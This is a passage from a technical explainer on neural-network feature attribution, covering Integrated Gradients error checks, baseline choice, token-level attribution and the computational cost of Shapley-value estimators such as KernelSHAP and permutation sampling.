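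The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the interesting question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold when the training procedure is symmetric. If nothing in the data or the algorithm favours one of the two features, each should rank higher in half of the training runs.

They measured the effect on a dataset of breast tumours with 30 features, which makes 435 pairs. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program for building ensembles of decision trees, and scored the features with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Two nearly redundant features, the worst perimeter and the worst area of the tumour's cells (correlation 0.98), swapped order in 48% of comparisons between models. 162 of the pairs (37%) swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons. With 20 small neural networks, 380 pairs (87%) swapped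 that often.

Some of this instability has causes other than collinearity. SHAP scores for neural networks are estimated from random samples, and when Caraker and colleagues recomputed the scores of one fixed network 20 times, sampling noise alone made 47 pairs unstable. The models had also used different splits of the data into training and test sets. When XGBoost models shared one split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, so the figure for neural networks may also be too high. With 87% of all pairs affected, collinearity can hardly be the only cause, since many features of similar importance would also change places in a dataset of 569 patients. The experiments used SHAP, not IG, but the theorem applies to any importance score, including the average size of IG attributions over a dataset.

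Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. For the perimeter and area pair, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. Averages of 50 never disagreed, but there were only 50 models to average. Such an average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which suits a researcher asking which measurements of a tumour matter. But a patient asking about one network's diagnosis needs the attribution for that network, even if retraining would have changed it.

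## Computing Integrated Gradients and checking the result

IG needs each feature's average slope along the straight line from baseline to input. No simple formula gives that average for an ordinary deep network, so software takes the gradient at $m$ points on the line and averages the results:

$$a_i \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big)$$

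The position $\alpha_k$ lies between 0 (the baseline) and 1 (the input). Sundararajan and colleagues use $\alpha_k = k/m$, the right-hand end of each of $m$ equal intervals. Midpoints, $\alpha_k = (k - \tfrac12)/m$, are another common choice and need no extra gradients. The procedure is:

1. Choose one output number to explain, a baseline $x'$ and a number of steps $m$.
2. Build the $m$ inputs $x' + \alpha_k(x - x')$.
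3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each of them to get its gradient.
4. Average the $m$ gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x_i'$.
6. Run the network on the input and the baseline, and compare the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$.

The choice of output affects the attributions. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A probability close to 1 barely changes even when its logit changes a lot, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) explains logits to avoid this saturation. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a feature adds 5 to every logit, no probability changes, yet IG on a single logit credits the feature with 5. Explaining the difference between two logits removes this problem and shows why one class scored higher than the other.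 *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this for Phi-3 language models that label a text "Evaluation" or "Deployment".

### A worked example

Take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ again, with baseline 0 and input 2, where the exact IG score is 1. With $m = 4$, the right-hand ends are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the last two. At $x = 1$ the ReLU receives exactly zero, where software conventionally takes its slope to be 0. The average slope is therefore 0.25, and the score is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, half of what it should be. More steps shrink the error:

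| Points used | $m = 4$ | $m = 20$ | $m = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand ends | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Midpoints | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $m = 4$, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. Two fall on each side of the kink, so they give the exact answer, though this is partly luck. With $m = 5$, the middle point lands on the kink and the score is 0.8, the same as with right-hand endpoints.

The completeness check in step 6 exposes these errors even when the exact integral is unknown. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores should add up to 1, and 0.5 is too low. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend raising $m$ until the sum is within about 5% of the change in output. Here 20 steps fail that test and 100 pass. The check also catches many coding mistakes, such as multiplying by $x_i$ instead of $x_i - x_i'$ when the baseline isn't zero.

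### What the completeness check can miss

Passing the check doesn't prove that each score is right, because errors can cancel. Consider

$$g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = f(x_1) - f(x_2) + x_3$$

with the input $(2, 2, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros. The exact scores are $(1, -1, 1)$. Four right-hand ends give $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$. Both sets add up to 1, which is exactly the change in output, so the check finds no error even though two of the three scores are only half the size they should be.

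This can happen because the sum involves only one integral. At any point on the line, adding up $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ over all features gives the slope of the output with respect to $\alpha$. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that the gap in the check equals the numerical error in integrating that slope. The individual scores are $n$ separate integrals, each with its own error. Swain and Singhi (2024) note in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the gap is therefore only a lower bound on the total error, so a large gap proves that the scores are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the gap is small.

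A stable ranking doesn't prove that the scores are correct either. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used a variant of IG that samples points at random to explain a language model's uncertainty about answers to medical questions, measured from 0 to 1. On four artificial test cases with other prompts as baselines, more sampling hardly changed the order of the tokens (median rank correlation 0.995), but the sum of the scores differed from the required total by a median of 0.065. With a baseline of zeros, the correlation was still 0.984, but the median difference was 0.64 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

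A better test is to increase $m$ and compare the individual scores as well as their sum. In the three-feature example, going from 4 to 8 steps changes the first score from 0.5 to 0.75, so 4 steps were too few. Achara and colleagues compare whole lists of scores in this way. When they switched from random sampling to ordinary IG with denser points and 32-bit arithmetic, the largest gap on the four cases with matched baseline prompts fell to about 0.00001.

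### How many steps

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5%. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000, which they put down to its being highly nonlinear. These figures describe the networks of the time, and the low end of the range now looks optimistic even for some of those. Swain and Singhi measured the average gap for Inception V3, an image classifier of that generation, on about 40,000 photographs that it classified correctly:

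| Steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, evenly spaced points | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| IG, better-placed points | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

Even 128 steps left the average above 5%.

To place the points better, Swain and Singhi first use 200 images to estimate how fast the gradient changes along the line. For Inception V3 it changes fastest at about $\alpha = 0.1$, where the fading-in picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. They then put more points there and reuse the same positions for every other image. When few steps are used, this reduces the number needed by close to half, but the advantage is gone by 128 steps. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise reports that concentrating the points has only a minor effect on plain IG, although it helps the paper's own modified method.

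Numerical analysis explains why some networks need so many steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard bound for right-hand ends. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the line has length $d$, the error in the sum is at most

$$\frac{L\,d^2}{2m}$$

Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many steps, and a gradient that changes quickly needs more steps to reach the same bound. For smooth functions, the midpoint error shrinks with $1/m^2$, so doubling the steps cuts it to about a quarter. A ReLU network isn't smooth because its gradient jumps at every kink, so no finite $L$ exists and the midpoint rule loses its guaranteed advantage. It is still a sensible default because it takes the same amount of computation.

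Integrated Gradients can be computed exactly for some networks. Swain and Singhi describe an earlier method, ExactLine, that finds every kink along the line in a network made of piecewise-linear parts, but it needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. Feng and colleagues instead designed a network for graph data, such as molecules, whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. Each of its four blocks at most doubles the degree, so the output has degree at most 16 and its slopes at most 15. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule with unevenly spaced and weighted points, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ points, so 8 points are enough. On five datasets, the network's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of an ordinary equivalent. But one has to choose this architecture before training, and the guarantee of exactness doesn't extend to ReLU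 networks or to any model whose explained output passes through a softmax.

The number of steps, $m$, varies widely in 2026 practice. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, uses 8 steps. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* uses 50. Achara and colleagues needed 512 for most of their baseline prompts and 2,048 for a few, so a single explanation with 128 baselines required 73,216 gradients. No fixed number is safe for all of these cases, so it is better to keep doubling $m$ until both the sum and the individual scores settle.

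### Choosing the baseline

Completeness holds for any baseline, so adding steps can't fix a bad one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the network's output is near zero, so that the attributions account for almost all of the output for the input. They say the baseline should also carry no signal of its own. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but attributions relative to that picture would partly describe the microscope. A black image usually meets both conditions. An image of random noise can too, though they suggest that black may show edges more cleanly.

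With a black baseline, however, black pixels always score zero, however much the network relies on them, because IG multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero for any feature that equals its baseline value. For example, the two-pixel network $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ responds to a bright pixel next to a dark one. It outputs 1 at the input $(1, 0)$ and 0 for both an all-black and an all-white picture.

| Baseline | Score of the bright pixel | Score of the dark pixel |
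|---|---|---|
| Black, $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| White, $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 1 and passes the completeness check. With the black baseline, the dark pixel gets a score of zero, although turning it white would take the output from 1 to 0. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird by its black pixels. They mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the scores for a black and a white baseline, as in the last row. No pixel then automatically gets a zero, because none can equal both baselines.

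Expected Gradients extends this idea to many baselines, usually examples from the training data. Its inventors argued that black and white pictures are unlike anything the network has seen. The method averages over baselines as well as over positions on the line:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Each sample draws one baseline and one position on the path from that baseline to the input, both at random. With enough samples, the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. They therefore explain how the output differs from the output for a typical example. In a model that predicts risk, a patient's normal blood sugar might get a negative score because other patients' values are higher.

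Random sampling can require many gradients. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Achara and colleagues found that 1,024 samples from 1,024 baseline prompts didn't give a stable enough ranking, but averaging three such sets met their criteria. When they instead computed a full integral for each baseline, they checked each one for completeness before averaging, because positive and negative errors from different baselines can cancel out.

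### Noisy gradients and curved paths

IG heatmaps of photographs are often speckled, with high scores scattered over the background. Some of the speckle comes from using too few steps. Lundstrom and colleagues write that researchers generally blame the rest on sharp fluctuations in the gradient, which the integral accumulates. One remedy is to add random noise to the input several times, run IG on each noisy copy and average the scores. This gives smoother maps, but the scores describe a neighbourhood of the input, and computing them takes several times as much computation.

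Other variants change the path. Guided IG follows a path that avoids regions with steep gradients. Blur IG uses a heavily blurred copy of the picture as the baseline and gradually sharpens it. In Swain and Singhi's measurements at 128 steps, Guided IG's scores missed the required total by 61% on average, compared with 11% for Blur IG and 7% for plain IG. In practice, Guided IG's path depends on how many points the software uses and where it puts them, so adding points also changes the path. Because the path also depends on the network, the method does not satisfy linearity.

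*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* keeps the path near real data by routing it through observed members of a cohort. It does not claim that this alone reduces numerical error.

Whether some of the speckle is noise depends on what the scores are for. *IDGI* (2023) points out that part of each small step along the path leaves the output unchanged but still contributes to the scores, and proposes removing that part as noise. For $F = x_1 + x_2$ with baseline $(0, 1)$ and input $(1, 0)$, the output is 1 along the whole path, so this would remove everything and give both features a score of zero. IG gives $(1, -1)$, which seems to better describe two changes that offset each other.

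Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) raise a related objection in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*. In their test, the first feature is a signal plus noise, $z + \epsilon$, and the second is the noise $\epsilon$ alone. The network subtracts the second from the first to recover $z$, then computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$. With $z = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a baseline of zeros, IG gives scores of 0.6 and −0.1. They count the −0.1 as a failure because the second feature contains no information about the target. Their variant weights the gradients by patterns learned from the data, which brings that score close to zero. But the network does use the second feature, since setting it to zero would raise the output from 0.5 to 0.6. IG's scores are therefore right for debugging the network, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which features carry information about the target.

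A more serious problem is that IG scores can change sharply when the input barely changes. Take $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute, with a baseline of zeros. At $(1.00, 1.01)$ the second feature is larger along the whole line from the baseline, so IG gives $(0, 1.01)$. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ it gives $(1.01, 0)$. The output is 1.01 both times, but all the credit has moved from the second feature to the first. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions on which IG can be this sensitive. If the gradient changes only gradually, the scores do too, but this isn't guaranteed for ReLU networks. More integration steps don't help, because both attributions are already numerically exact, but recomputing the scores after a tiny change to the input at least reveals the problem.

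### Tokens and embeddings

A language model receives each token as an index number. Taking a slope with respect to that number would be meaningless, since token 5,001 isn't slightly more of anything than token 5,000. The model's first layer converts each index into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and IG treats these embeddings as the input. The path moves every embedding in a straight line from its baseline to its actual value, and the score of token $t$ is the sum over its coordinates $j$:

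$$a_t = \sum_j (e_{t,j} - e'_{t,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t,j}}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Summing a token's coordinate scores preserves completeness and the sign of the token's effect. Some studies instead use the L2 norm of the scores, which preserves neither. For example, a token with coordinate scores of 0.5 and −0.5 has a sum of 0 but a norm of about 0.71. Achara and colleagues use the norm to rank tokens and the signed sum to check the calculation, which is reasonable as long as nobody interprets the norms as shares of the output.

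The zero vector was the original baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. That argument holds up less well for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that the gradients along the path are very large near the zero baseline, where the input looks like nothing in the training data. These gradients concentrate on the first few tokens because of attention sinks, the tendency of these models to direct much of their attention to the start of a text whatever it contains. In one example, the large attributions to early tokens obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered for the prediction.

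*Jacobian Scopes* also compares 20-step IG with a single gradient multiplied by the input, on six models and two datasets. In a test that deletes the top-ranked tokens, IG did clearly worse in six of the twelve model-dataset combinations, about equally well in five and clearly better in one. This is good evidence against IG with a zero baseline and 20 steps, but weaker evidence against IG in general, since 20 steps may be far too few for these models. *GrAInS* (2025) used IG to find tokens for steering language and vision-language models, and found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

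Special tokens, such as padding, are the usual alternative to a baseline of zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model that generates text one token at a time never learned to treat padding or zeros as missing information. A model trained to fill in masked tokens has a natural baseline, because it learned to treat the mask token as an unknown token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a masked prompt as the baseline for models that generate text by unmasking it over many rounds. Even with a good baseline, the points between the baseline and the input aren't words. For example, the vector halfway between "fantastic" and a mask matches no token.

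Most prompts also contain instructions and formatting whose scores are not of interest. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* leaves those tokens unchanged in the baseline and replaces only the user's text with padding. The unchanged tokens therefore score zero, and the remaining scores still add up to the change in output. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* sets everything to zero in the baseline and afterwards discards the scores of the instructions, so the remaining scores need not add up to the change in output.

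A baseline prompt must have the same number of tokens as the input, and altering it to fit can change the model's output. Achara and colleagues compared medical questions with versions that lacked a decisive test result, and padded and realigned the shorter versions to match. In one case, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 relative to the original shorter prompt, but raised it by 0.003 relative to the realigned one. The IG scores added up to almost exactly 0.003, so the completeness check passed even though the realigned prompt was no longer a valid stand-in for the original. Comparing the model's outputs on the baseline prompt before and after realignment can catch this problem.

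### Explaining a whole response

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes, and IG explains one output number at a time, so explaining a whole answer means running IG once per token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a model that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, and found, for example, that "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning". With 50 steps per run, a 200-token answer takes 10,000 gradients. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which presents a different gradient method that also scores each output token, reports the same roughly linear growth in computation.

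One can avoid the repetition by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response and explaining the total, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th response token, and $y_{<t}$ are the response tokens before it. The response stays fixed while the prompt moves along the path. Because IG is linear, the scores for the total equal the sum of the scores for the separate tokens, so a single run of 50 gradients gives the same totals as 200 runs. But the single run doesn't separate the scores by response token, so it would show that "morning" mattered to the translation without showing which German word it affected.

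*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same total change in output without integrating along a path. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens masked, then passes the difference back through the layers using rules that treat a ReLU as DeepLIFT does. The scores add up to the change in output with no integration error, but the method, like DeepLIFT, violates implementation invariance.

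Holding the response fixed also hides part of the prompt's influence. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result, writes it down, and then uses it in its answer. If we explain only the answer, the numbers in the question may score low, because the model could take the intermediate result from its own text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) shows that adding up the prompt's direct influence on each output token misses this indirect influence too. The paper instead traces influence back through the earlier generated tokens.

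Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use IG to estimate which parts of a model's own reasoning mattered to its answer. They run IG on the reasoning text with a padding baseline, then group the tokens into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A segment's strength is the sum of its absolute token scores divided by the square root of its length. They use absolute values because a wrong turn can lower the probability of the right answer and still be a necessary step towards it. In mathematical reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. They argue that IG captures indirect influence better than deleting one segment at a time. This is true of influence that passes through the model's internal activations, but the later text stays fixed here too,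 so IG can't measure how an early segment changed what the model went on to write.

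## Counting the model passes that direct methods need

A prediction takes one forward pass, which gives the output for one input. An explanation takes more passes because it concerns how the output would differ for other inputs. A backward pass adds only the slopes at a single input, so IG runs a forward and a backward pass at each of its $m$ points, or $2m$ passes in total. That is 40 passes for 20 steps, 100 for 50 and 1,024 for 512.

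The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features, since one backward pass gives the slopes for all of them. Perturbation methods don't use slopes, so the number of passes they need grows with the number of features, sometimes very quickly.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues count passes instead of seconds because the count hardly depends on the hardware or the code. The count is still a rough measure, since a backward pass usually takes more computation than a forward pass.

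### Hiding one feature at a time

Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, hides one part of the input at a time. It goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covered parts of an image with a grey square to check whether a classifier was responding to the object or to its surroundings.

With $n$ features, occlusion takes $n + 1$ forward passes, including one for the unaltered input. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so scoring each patch takes 197 passes. Moving the occluding square one pixel at a time gives a finer map but takes about 50,000 passes. The map also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds that 35 pixels gives a good balance between sharp and smooth maps.

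Besides missing interactions, as with the two adjectives in "a fantastic, wonderful performance", occlusion can give a score with a surprising sign. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these outputs for "not very good" when padding replaces some of the words (the numbers are illustrative):

| Words left | none | not | very | good | not very | not good | very good | not very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
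| Output | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Hiding "good" raises the output from 0.3 to 0.4, so occlusion gives "good" a score of −0.1, as if it were a negative word. But when "not" is hidden, adding "good" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9. To capture both effects, a method has to test the word with different combinations of the other words hidden.

### The Shapley value and its exponential cost

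The Shapley value tries every combination. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and the others take their baseline values. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways.

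In the example, adding "good" changes the model's output by 0.3 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", 0.4 for "very" and −0.1 for "not very". Weighting these changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding them gives "good" a Shapley value of 0.1. The same calculation gives −0.35 for "not" and 0.05 for "very". The three values add up to −0.2, the change in output from 0.5 for the empty text to 0.3 for the full text.

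This calculation used all eight entries in the table. Each feature is either present or hidden, so $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, and the formula uses every one. For 14 tokens that means 16,384 passes, which is feasible. For 30 features it is more than a billion, or about 12 days at 1,000 passes per second, and for 512 tokens it is about $10^{154}$. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that exact algorithms avoid this enumeration for some kinds of model with known structure, including linear models and decision trees. For an ordinary deep network with more than about 20 features, the practical option is to estimate the Shapley values.

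Finding $v(S)$ for one subset may take more than one pass. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that share the visible values. That average is hard to compute, so a common approximation fills in the hidden features with values from other rows of the data. Fumagalli and colleagues use 50 such rows for their tabular models, so each subset takes 50 passes.

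### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value from a few random orders of the features. For each order, it starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. It then averages each feature's credits over the orders.

With the order "good", "very", "not", the output goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.3, so the credits are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.6. The reverse order gives −0.1 to "not", 0 to "very" and −0.1 to "good". The averages are 0.1 for "good", 0.05 for "very" and −0.35 for "not", which are exactly the Shapley values. Two orders are enough here because the words interact only in pairs. In each order, the later word of a pair gets the whole effect of their interaction, so averaging an order with its reverse splits that effect equally between them. Interactions among three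 or more features generally require more orders.

One order takes about $n$ passes. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this means 10,000 passes for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, whereas they needed 20 to 300 gradients for IG. Schwarzenberg and colleagues calculate that 20 orders for a text of 512 tokens take 20 × 512 = 10,240 passes. Short inputs need far fewer passes. For two of their examples, each a pair of sentences, 20 orders took 380 and 700.

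### Fitting a regression to the outputs

LIME and KernelSHAP also hide random combinations of features, but they estimate all the scores together by fitting a linear model to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

1. Draw $N$ random subsets of the features, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Hide the other features and run the target model on each altered input.
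3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a limited number of features.

The coefficients are the attribution. The method needs $N$ passes regardless of the number of features, though more features generally require more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing example with random forests, and explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

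The linear model may fit badly if the target model is strongly non-linear near the input, but this shows up in the error on the samples. A poor choice of features is harder to fix. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". Hiding patches can't explain that prediction, because the tone covers the whole picture.

LIME's user chooses the distance and how quickly the weights fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights turns the regression into a way of computing Shapley values, which they called KernelSHAP. It chooses the scores that minimise

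$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to completeness, $\sum_i a_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The outer sum runs over all subsets except the empty and the full one. If it includes every such subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of subsets, the solution is an estimate that approaches them as the sample grows.

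The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With six features, a subset of one or five has a weight of 0.167, a subset of two or four has 0.042, and a subset of three has 0.028. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to an input with almost everything hidden, because such an input is far from the original.

KernelSHAP's linear model may predict the classifier's outputs poorly. For "not very good", the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With these values, the linear model predicts 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.65 for "very good", but the classifier outputs 0.9. The scores correctly split the total change according to Shapley's rule, but adding up some of them doesn't show what the classifier would output given only those words.

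KernelSHAP gives a six-word text with five words replaced by padding the same weight as one with a single word replaced, so it relies on inputs that may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Filling in values from other rows of a table doesn't necessarily help, because those values may conflict with the ones that remain. If the table contains two measurements of each patient's height, replacing only one can produce a patient who is both 190 cm and 160 cm tall. Taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves on such inputs.

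### When explanations use more passes than training

Schwarzenberg and colleagues compare these counts with the cost of training the target model. They take a classifier trained on 100,000 examples for 10 epochs (complete runs through the data). Training it takes a million forward and a million backward passes, or two million in all. With IG at 20 steps, explanations reach that total after 2,000,000 / 40 = 50,000 inputs. With Shapley sampling on 512 tokens, they reach it after about 195. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

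| Method | Passes per explanation (512 tokens) | Explanations that use as many passes as training |
|---|---|---|
| IG, 20 steps | 40 | 50,000 |
| IG, 50 steps | 100 | 20,000 |
| Occlusion | 513 | about 3,900 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 400 |
| Shapley sampling, 20 orders | 10,240 | about 195 |

The figure for Shapley sampling is somewhat too low as a measure of computation, because Shapley sampling uses only forward passes while half of the training passes run backward. If a gradient takes four to five times as much computation as a forward pass alone, Shapley sampling matches the computation used in training after roughly 390 to 490 explanations. The figures for IG stay the same, since IG uses forward and backward passes in the same proportion as training. The calculation also leaves out pretraining. A classifier built on a large language model inherits a network that took far more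 than two million passes to train, though the classifier's owner usually didn't pay for them.

The importance of these pass counts depends on how many predictions need an explanation. A developer who examines 200 errors can practically use any of these methods, except perhaps Shapley sampling on a very large model. A service that attaches a 20-step IG explanation to every prediction runs 41 passes per input instead of one.

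### How many evaluations an accurate estimate takes

Twenty orders or 5,000 samples are conventions, and neither guarantees a particular accuracy. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, measured what accuracy costs. They trained a learned explainer to output Shapley values in one pass, then counted how many evaluations of $v(S)$ direct estimators needed to come equally close to the true values. They used three tabular datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features:

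| Estimator | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, each subset paired with its complement | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, each order paired with its reverse | 200–500 |

On a fourth dataset, with 17 features, the direct estimators needed at least 200 model passes and in some cases nearly 1,000. These counts depend on how accurate this explainer is, and matching a worse one would have taken fewer passes. With 12 features, an exact answer takes only 4,096 passes. The range of 200 to 2,000 is therefore a fair guide for tables with about this many features, but not for images or long texts.

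Pairing helped both estimators, and Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. Any function $v$ is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a subset and its complement (all the features not in the subset), and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part contributes nothing to a Shapley value, because adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes it by the opposite amount to adding $i$ to the other features outside $S$, and the formula weights these two changes equally. An estimator that evaluates both a subset and its complement can remove the even part by subtracting one output from the other.

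Their own estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It uses decision trees to find combinations of features that seem to matter, then includes those combinations in the regression. They compared it with other estimators at about 100 evaluations per feature. LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP, and RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the outputs and then corrects for their errors. The table gives mean squared errors:

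| | Sentiment model, 14 tokens | Image model, 16 patches | Crime data, 101 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,705 | 11,126 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

The newer estimators are much more accurate. On the sentiment model, permutation sampling has 20 times the error of RegressionMSR. Mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so permutation sampling would need about 28,800 evaluations to match RegressionMSR, more than the 16,384 that an exact calculation needs. OddSHAP's advantage is clearest on larger tables, where the target models are tree ensembles. On the two neural networks, it does about as well as RegressionMSR.

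Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer model evaluations because it assumes that five or more features never interact. It did well on most of the tree models, but on the two neural networks its errors were larger than those of permutation sampling, apparently because such interactions are common in those networks. A method that works on tabular data may therefore fail on the models that take the most computation to explain.

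All these estimators choose their subsets without using the outputs. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses the outputs to maintain a statistical model of $v$, including how uncertain each value is, and next evaluates the subset expected to reduce the uncertainty about the scores most. This needs fewer evaluations, but choosing the subsets can take up to 23 hours for one explanation with 2,048 evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with about the same overall accuracy, partly by modelling only the odd part. Across 14 of its test cases, which included language and image models, it matched OddSHAP's average accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

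A method that needs fewer model passes isn't always faster. When Rundel and colleagues assumed 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than their method because it spends less time on its own calculations. Their method was faster at 0.1 seconds or more per evaluation.

### Running the passes together

Those timings assume that the evaluations run one after another, but a graphics processor can run many inputs at once as a batch. The model can evaluate each of the 20 pictures on an IG path without the results for the others, and the same is true of the altered inputs in occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. If all of a method's inputs fit into memory together, the user may wait little longer than for a single input.

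Batching shortens the wait, but the total computation stays the same because the target model still has to process every input. The processor is unavailable for other work while it runs the batch, so a service with constant requests gains less from batching a single explanation than a developer with an idle machine. With long texts or a large model, a batch of 20 inputs may not fit in memory, particularly when computing gradients, because the backward pass needs the stored intermediate values of every input.

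Batching also complicates comparisons of running time. Schwarzenberg and colleagues ran their direct methods on one input at a time, partly because of memory limits, but ran their learned explainer in batches. They acknowledge that this made the comparison unfair. They expect that direct methods could run faster than measured, but would still be slower than the learned explainer because they need more passes.

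### Rules that need only one backward pass

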